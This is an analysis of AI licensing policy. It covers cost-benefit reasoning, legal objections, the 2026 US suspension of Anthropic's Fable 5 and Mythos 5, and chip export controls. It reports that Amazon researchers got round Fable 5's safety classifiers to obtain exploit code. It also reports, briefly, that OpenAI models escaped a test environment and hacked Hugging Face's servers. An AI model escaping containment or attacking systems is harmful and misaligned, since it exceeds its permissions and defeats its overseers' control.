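That last safeguard works badly in the hard case, where the model is safe as deployed, at least on a literal reading, but becomes dangerous in someone else's hands. If the evaluator missed this danger and the agency noticed it, the agency could do nothing. Supporters have to choose how much discretion to allow the agency, and any rule that limits abuse will also prevent some justified refusals.

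### Developers outside the rule

A national licence applies to companies that want to do business in the country, which for the United States include a large share of frontier developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models. Countries with smaller markets have less influence. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict British rules might deny the public the benefits of AI without much reducing the risk worldwide, although doing nothing would leave the country with few means of defence.

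Open-weight models from abroad are a bigger gap in licensing. A government can keep a foreign company out of its market, but it can hardly stop people from downloading a model's weights. If a comparable model is already available, refusing to license a domestic one prevents little harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* allows for this by proposing to count an ability as dangerous only if access to the model adds significantly to the risk that exists without it.

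Supporters can reply that refusing a licence gives governments time to prepare. Anderljung and colleagues found in 2023 that competitors usually matched a newly announced result within one or two years. A government could use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and repair vulnerable software. But Anthropic says in its framework that the most important of these defences take years to build, so the delay helps only a government that has already started building them.

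Anthropic's proposal covers a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on research. It does not cover a person who spends $600 on fine-tuning. No realistic licensing system could supervise everyone who modifies a model at home, so a regulator could intervene only at the original release.

### The price of delay

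The earlier example of 100 applications shows roughly what the cost premise requires. The review stops 3.6 unsafe deployments, wrongly refuses 9.5 safe models and delays another 85.5 safe ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that each wrong refusal costs society $200 million and each delay $10 million. The total is about $2.8 billion, so licensing pays for itself only if the average unsafe deployment would do more than about $770 million of harm. If 1 application in 100 were unsafe instead of 5, that threshold would be about $4 billion.

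That average includes the many unsafe releases that cause no catastrophe. If one in ten led to a catastrophe and the rest did no damage, each catastrophe would have to cost $7.7 billion in the first version and $40 billion in the second. A bad pandemic would cost far more than either amount, but most cyberattacks would not. This is a reason to require licenses only for a short list of extreme dangers and leave lesser ones to other laws.

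A regulator that refused every model that someone might cheaply make dangerous could end up refusing most capable open-weight models. Some of those refusals would weaken defence against cyberattacks, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who repair them.

Another objection is that licensing favors incumbents, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over billions in revenue more easily than a newcomer with little revenue. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The effect matters more than the motive, and *Frontier AI Regulation* concedes that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is expert.

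The usual remedy is to exempt small developers, as Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds do. This protects competition but reduces coverage, especially if dangerous models come to need less computation to train, as Anthropic thinks they may. The white paper also suggests subsidised testing for newcomers, which avoids that trade-off but costs public money.

### Speech and due process

American courts could strike down a licensing law even if all five premises were true. Under the First Amendment, they are suspicious of any "prior restraint", a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program, and a district court agreed that software could be speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the form of a program that only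 machines read, and the case never reached the Supreme Court.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude from this and later cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if it did protect the weights, they expect courts to allow a licensing requirement for release, because developers would have ways to contest a refusal. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend in court, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. These are predictions about unsettled law, and both writers favour restricting dangerous models.

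They consider due-process objections negligible, but advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company has less cause to complain if it learns the rules before training a model than if it learns them after spending a billion dollars. They consider the pace of government the most serious obstacle. Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts do not let agencies claim powers this large under old ones, and the agency would then have to write rules through procedures that may be too slow for AI. If they are too slow, the legal objection becomes another objection about whether the government is competent to regulate AI.

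### Lighter alternatives

The mildest alternative is registration, in which a developer tells the government what it is building and then goes ahead without waiting for approval. This puts little burden on developers and gives officials the information they would need to write better tests, which is why *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats it as a first step towards approval. Registration alone would not stop anything. In the hard case, where an attacker modifies a model, the government would know only whose model it was.

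OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the plan that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, adds a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before release but no power to refuse release. OpenAI presumably hopes that few companies would ignore a bad result, particularly if they could later be sued. It has since called for shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. The evaluation would need these bars to have an agreed point of failure, and somebody would still need the authority to enforce them.

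Liability leaves the decision to the developer but makes mistakes more expensive. The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, so that victims would not have to prove negligence using evidence held by the company. In Shavell's model, this raises the chance that a developer has to pay but not the amount it is able to pay. Compulsory insurance would raise that amount. For the hypothetical company that could cause $10 billion of harm, $10 billion of cover would raise the amount at stake from $1 billion to $5 billion, and strict liability could bring it closer to the full harm. This would give the company a reason to take more care only if the insurer could tell careful developers from careless ones and charge them accordingly. An insurer might also refuse cover, in which case a private company would be deciding who may release a model.

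Liability has one advantage in the hard case, because an original developer that courts held responsible for foreseeable modifications would have a strong reason to try the $600 attack itself before publishing. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would treat developers as manufacturers and let victims recover the whole loss from any responsible company in the supply chain. But even full compensation could not reverse an epidemic.

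A government could also license the developer instead of each model, much as it licenses banks. *Frontier AI Regulation* mentions this choice only in a footnote, but its suggested conditions for a development licence would suit this design: security against theft, records of incidents, and a risk assessment before each training run. The regulator would inspect the company periodically and could suspend its licence. Updates would not have to wait for approval, a considerable benefit when models change every few months. But a well-run company could still release a dangerous model. In particular, it could release weights that others could misuse, unless the licence required it to test for this.

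The last design lets developers release models freely unless the government intervenes. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act work this way. A bill that Senate negotiators were drafting in September 2026 might too. According to Stan, it would let the government block certain models and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would instead put the burden on the government. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's law, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

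Critics called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had itself warned against this kind of "evaluator shopping" in its June framework. After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the clause that overrides state laws.

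Court review protects well against favouritism, and a power that officials rarely use delays few safe models. The weakness is the requirement that the danger be "imminent". When the developer in the hard case publishes the weights, nobody has modified them yet, so a government lawyer would struggle to convince a judge that an attack was close. The model would be on thousands of computers by the time the lawyer had the evidence.

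## The United States in 2026: voluntary review that works like a licence

No American statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model, and officials still describe the review system as voluntary. But in June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most capable models after the government restricted who could use them, and OpenAI held back its newest model at the government's request.

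In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. It was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic shared it only with the companies and agencies in Project Glasswing, which used it to repair their own systems (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). From about late April, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with several agencies on the approach that became an executive order.

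### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Because the test covers only cyber abilities, it would not catch a model that was dangerous solely because of the information it could provide about biological viruses.

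The other was a framework that developers may join. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. Because the 30 days cover only the period before trusted partners get the model, a developer that follows the whole process could wait much longer before a general release. The order does not specify what happens if officials dislike what they find.

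The clause disclaiming any mandatory licence means only that section 3 cannot be read as authority for one. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws and provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court. A department could therefore still require a licence if another statute authorised it, and a developer could not sue to enforce the disclaimer.

Some people in government had wanted a tougher order. Chatham House cites reports that lobbying cut the access period from 90 days to 30. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that Trump had put off an earlier version because he did not want to threaten the American lead over China. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, secured the disclaimer because he feared that the biggest laboratories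 would capture a licensing system. The main news in that article, published ten days after the order, was that the Commerce Department had just imposed a licence.

### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had used. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic says it set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

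Fable 5 had already gone through a review close to the one the order describes. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. It says none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

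It is less clear whether the government approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that it had received approval to deploy. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and the first describes only a lack of objection, which is well short of approval.

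On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

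The two sides give different accounts of that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration tried for hours without success to get Anthropic to pull the model. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have imposed the controls if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

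Both accounts could be true. A company may resist for hours because nobody has shown it the evidence, and officials may see that resistance as complacency.

The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit group, describes a directive that led to a shutdown within ninety minutes. On Axios' timeline, however, the ninety minutes relate to the earlier phone call and had passed before the formal order arrived.

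### An export licence for a chatbot

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. According to Bloomberg News (2026), which saw a copy, it required Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement would last until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export licensing agency, revised or withdrew it.

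The document was an "is informed" letter. Export rules are normally public and apply to everyone, but BIS can also privately inform one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Lawfare notes that BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A chip maker that receives one can hold back a shipment, but Anthropic had none to hold back because its users send questions to computers it controls.

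To reach those users, the letter relied partly on the "deemed export" rule. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Releasing it to an Indian engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa, for example, counts as an export to India. The rule does not cover American citizens or permanent residents.

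Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, allows BIS to demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter asserted that risk without giving evidence.

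The Commerce Department's licence requirement was much wider than the stated danger of Chinese and Russian spying. It also covered Canadians, Japanese banks and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for responding with a worldwide requirement.

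Anthropic cut off Americans too, although the letter did not tell it to, because the order applied immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It was already keeping foreign adversaries out, but it could not easily tell a French student in Ohio from her American neighbour. If Anthropic had verified its users' citizenship in advance, it could have kept serving the Americans among them.

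Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to do this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in Harvard Law Review, argues that the rule on deemed exports covers the "release" of technology or source code, and that a Fable 5 user receives neither. The user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 under which remote use of software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

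The doubters have the stronger argument, at least on the rules as BIS had explained them before June. Commerce's best reply is that access can leak the technology. A rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the same regulations exempt object code from the rule on deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

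Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so no court had to rule on the directive quickly.

Four members of the House, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick on 18 June. Two of them later sponsored bills, Jay Obernolte the FRONTIER Act and Ted Lieu the AI Kill Switch Act. In the letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four asked what tests lay behind the decision, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the statute requires, before it identified the models as an emerging technology.

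### How access came back

Officials gave at least three reasons for the controls, and each implied a different condition for lifting them. Sacks wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem so that Fable 5 could return to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Lutnick's letter was about foreign spies. Anthropic could improve its classifiers and screen its customers, but it could not harden the government's systems.

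On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

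The model with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the models, since officials can vouch for a short list of organisations more easily than for the general public. It makes little sense if the government was worried about a hole in Fable 5's safeguards. Chatham House notes that every organisation on the list was American. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost that access within days.

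Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

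Fixing one jailbreak technique gives little assurance that a model will resist the next. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it has begun drafting a common scale for their severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could find it. No such scale existed on 12 June, when officials and Anthropic had to argue about how serious Amazon's finding was.

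### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had planned to open its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned, it instead released the model to what it called a "small group of trusted partners", saying the government had requested this. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called this "bad news". Mayer Brown reports that the company described the arrangement as a short-term step towards broader availability and a repeatable process for later releases. Axios reports that the company also said reviews of this kind were not sustainable.

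Accounts differ slightly on who picked the partners. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called them government-approved, and Protect Democracy's complaint alleges a private agreement to limit distribution to partners the government had vetted.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The restricted preview had lasted about 12 days by then. Nobody has published a finding about GPT-5.6 that explains the restriction, or said what changed before the government agreed to lift it. No one has reported that OpenAI received an "is informed" letter, but it did as the government asked two weeks after seeing what happened to a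 competitor that had not.

### The July testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the Anthropic letter at a House budget hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that no interagency review had taken place or was required. The letter's stated purpose was to keep a technology away from foreign military intelligence, but the Defense Department had no formal say over it. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on "is informed" letters.

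Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's testing body.

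Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter. That does not prove he overruled them, since CAISI may have reached its view during the talks that followed, and strong safeguards on a very capable model might still leave too much risk. The government has not published the assessment that Kessler relied on, so outsiders cannot tell whether Lutnick overruled the experts.

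Kessler, who runs export licensing, tied the voluntary framework to the compulsory power when Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He answered that developers who don't follow the process in the June order now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict how far their models spread.

### A framework that nobody may copy

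Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline, around 1 August, but declined to publish it. A White House official told reporters on 3 August that the document being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, the White House presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Companies had commented on a draft, but nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Attendees have been working largely from memory.

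The public knows about the contents from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports their account that a covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that the document does not clearly define "state of the art". *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the document also includes a provision that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

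As reported, the framework leaves out open models and applies only to models that their developers can still switch off, as Anthropic did within hours. Yet the usual argument for pre-clearance is strongest for published weights, which developers cannot switch off. There is a practical reason for leaving out open models, since many of the best are Chinese and a voluntary American scheme was never going to bind their makers. But the framework also wouldn't cover an American developer that published the weights of a dangerous model.

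Secrecy may shrink coverage further. Companies that did not get a briefing may stay away because they do not know what they would be joining. People in the industry raised this concern with Semafor. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the document private "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

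Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies, and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the text, the names of the participants, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme, but not for the classified test or its threshold. The two sides agreed in September on a narrower list of documents, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of them.

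Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that came with the refusal. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. That seems to conflict with the official's remark in August, though an agency can classify a document later, or classify only part of it.

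The only document the index lists on legal authority is a draft executive order from 24 May. A president can use an executive order to direct agencies, but not to create a power over private companies that Congress has not granted. The withheld pages may contain a better legal theory, but the government has not publicly named a statute that supports the framework.

The other 28 records are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI laboratories which trusted partners were cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it drew these names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began clearing customers more than a month before the framework existed and continued well after it was complete.

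### Is it a licence?

Adam Conner has made the fullest case that the voluntary review works like a licence, in the Center for American Progress article and a later essay for Lawfare. He argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the export controls, the restricted preview and the secret framework together amount to one. People with very different politics agree, including Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

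The White House bases its denial on the disclaimer in the executive order and on officials' repeated description of the framework as voluntary. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told Axios in June that the administration was "collaborating with AI industry leaders" to balance innovation with national security. On this account, OpenAI chose to cooperate, and the Anthropic letter was a one-off response, under a different law, to a specific danger.

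Other officials have undercut that account. One told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos' level would need to go through the administration. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

For the few American companies with the most capable closed models, the system works like a licence, because a developer who is refused cannot easily go ahead anyway. On 12 June Anthropic declined a request to withdraw its models and received a binding order within hours. OpenAI then accepted a limit without such an order. These are only two cases, and a company with enough money and patience might beat an order in court. But a developer about to launch a product, or to sell shares to the public as Anthropic was preparing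 to do, has strong reasons not to try.

The voluntary review works poorly as a licence because AI developers in 2026 have no published standard to design for and no formal decision to appeal if officials ask them to wait. A drug company, by contrast, knows what evidence the FDA wants and roughly how long the review will take. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants it to be set by statute and based on technical facts. It objected that the June order met neither condition.

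Conner's main fear is abuse. No publicly known safeguard would stop officials from naming one political party's committee as a trusted partner and leaving out the other, though there is no evidence that they have done this. Such abuse is easy to suspect because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Conner acknowledges that another administration might have taken the same action against the models for legitimate reasons.

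### What the controls prevented

The reviewers either missed the problem before release or decided it was not worth acting on. Amazon's researchers reported it within three days of the launch. This supports Dario Amodei's old point that developers discover some things about a model only by deploying it widely. The government also depended on a warning from a company with its own commercial interests, though Amazon had money at stake both as an investor in Anthropic and as a seller of its models.

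The central dispute is whether the problem was serious. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones could identify them too. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the controls took away only what an attacker could get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

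This evidence depends heavily on Anthropic, which ran the comparison and gave Moussouris the report. The company's account also changed. In mid-June, Windows Report described it as maintaining that its safeguards had stopped the researchers from generating working exploit code, but in its post of 30 June the company acknowledged that Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating an exploit in one case. Still, the comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders with the report to check, and the government has offered no reply that anyone can examine.

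The government's failure to object before 9 June was a false clearance if it was right about the danger, and the letter of 12 June was a false refusal if Anthropic was right. The most charitable reading of the government's conduct is that a worrying report arrived late in the week, nobody could judge it overnight, and a pause was the cautious choice. That would justify a pause of a few days, but 18 days is harder to justify. It also doesn't explain why the department needed to cut off every foreigner in the world to get time to assess the report.

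Nobody has publicly identified an attack that the controls prevented. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no report of a jailbreak leading to a harmful result. This does not prove that the controls achieved nothing, because an attack that never happens leaves no trace. The government may also have used the time to strengthen its own systems, as one official had said it would. The drawbacks are easier to see. Glasswing partners lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did, and customers lost a product they had begun to rely on. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, cited the episode as a warning against depending on too few models.

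A much clearer harm came in July, and the review could not have stopped it. OpenAI was testing models internally when they escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Protect Democracy's complaint cites an outside investigation that found about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had hacked into other organisations in three cases, Fortune reported. The June order provides for 30 days of government access before a model is released to trusted partners, but OpenAI's models did their damage while still inside the company. The framework that officials completed a few weeks later has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

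## Licences for AI chips and for computing power rented at a distance

The kind of letter that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June came out of BIS's work on hardware. The bureau has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and its chip licences are the clearest case of compulsory pre-clearance in American AI policy. An exporter who ships a controlled chip without a licence breaks the law even if the customer is harmless. But licensing officials ask who will get the computing power, and rarely ask whether the model that runs on it is safe.

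### How officials decide on a licence

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips and rent them out from a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The exporter has to work out whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, BIS and three other departments consider whether to grant one.

The exporter begins by classifying the chip. US export rules give each kind of controlled product a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, and a further letter separates the most powerful (".a") from a weaker group (".b"). The letter depends mostly on total processing performance, or TPP:

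TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip could in theory perform per second. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so counting operations alone would make the same chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16. Multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this out, and if the results still differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

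An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the formula's factor of 2, so the chip's rating is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it performs about twice as many operations, which gives the same rating. The ".a" class starts at 4,800, so the H100 is rated at more than three times the threshold. A chip rated as low as 1,600 can also fall into the class if its silicon area is small enough.

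When a factory makes an advanced chip for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in the ".a" class, whatever figures the designer gives, unless the factory or the firm that packages the chip shows otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule in November removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is.

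Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination. The rules are strictest for Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Sales of advanced chips to two other country groups, which include some friendly countries such as Saudi Arabia, also need licences. Malaysia joined the list in November. A sale to an independent German company normally needs no licence.

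The exporter also has to find out who owns the buyer. If the Malaysian company belongs to a firm in Beijing, the sale needs a licence for that reason too, and would need one even if the data centre were in Frankfurt. The rule depends on the buyer's "ultimate parent", the company at the top of the chain of owners, so the sale still needs a licence if the Beijing firm owns the buyer through a holding company in Singapore.

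Some uses of a chip need a licence whoever the buyer is. These include foreign military intelligence work, which Lutnick cited against Anthropic, and, since November, renting out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A few exceptions let exporters skip the licence. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes one for certain chips going to embargoed countries, under which the exporter notifies BIS in advance so officials can weigh the security risk.

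If the sale needs a licence, BIS applies a review policy that sets the default decision. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. A presumption of approval is the reverse. Case-by-case review has no default, so officials have the most freedom and applicants find the outcome hard to predict.

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy have 30 days to recommend approving or refusing a licence. If they disagree, the case can go through two committees to a board of cabinet members and finally to the President. The whole process is supposed to take at most 90 days, but that limit doesn't count time spent checking the buyer on site or waiting for promises from a foreign government.

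Approval often comes with conditions. In January 2026, BIS moved chips of the class of Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The Federal Register text lists the conditions, none of which concerns the safety of a model. The applicant must show that the order will not leave American customers short of chips or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must screen its users to prevent anyone on a prohibited list from gaining remote access. An independent laboratory must test the chips' performance before they leave the country.

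### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022 and aimed them at China as a whole. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that American officials saw no way to cut off the military alone, because under China's policy of "military-civil fusion" the armed forces always have access to the best commercial AI. The controls also covered chips made outside the United States. *United States Announces Export Controls* notes that every high-end chip in the world has some connection to American technology, and that China had no substitutes of equal quality.

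The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers the A800, which matched its A100 in processing power but had slower links. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS for treating link speed as a chokepoint, since a maker could understate it or let customers change it after the sale. CSIS says BIS also underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, which is wasteful but works.

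The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule a year later. It dropped link speed as a test, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*, and added computing power per area of silicon. Chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by lowering a single specification. The revision also introduced the ultimate-parent test, which took effect on 17 November 2023.

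The rule on chip shipments did not cover renting. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips from third parties. Rented chips need not enter China, so the customer can use them without receiving a shipment that the rule would cover.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, and it made the weights of some AI models a controlled export for the first time. It sorted countries into three tiers, which determined how hard a licence was to get.

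| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for most local companies that certify their use; otherwise presumption of approval | No licence if the company stores them securely |
| 2 | Everyone else, including Brazil, India, Poland and Switzerland | Presumption of approval until the country has used up its quota, then refusal | Presumption of denial |
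| 3 | Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Each Tier 2 country had a quota of 790,000,000 TPP. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is 50,000 H100s, which matches Perkins Coie's figure. A government could double its country's quota by giving Washington certain assurances. Each buyer could also order up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 chips, without a licence.

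Large cloud companies from Tier 1 could apply for a general approval that let them build in Tier 2 outside the country quotas but limited how they could distribute their chips across countries. An American company with a million chips could have put at most 500,000 of them abroad, at most 250,000 in Tier 2, and at most 70,000 in any single Tier 2 country.

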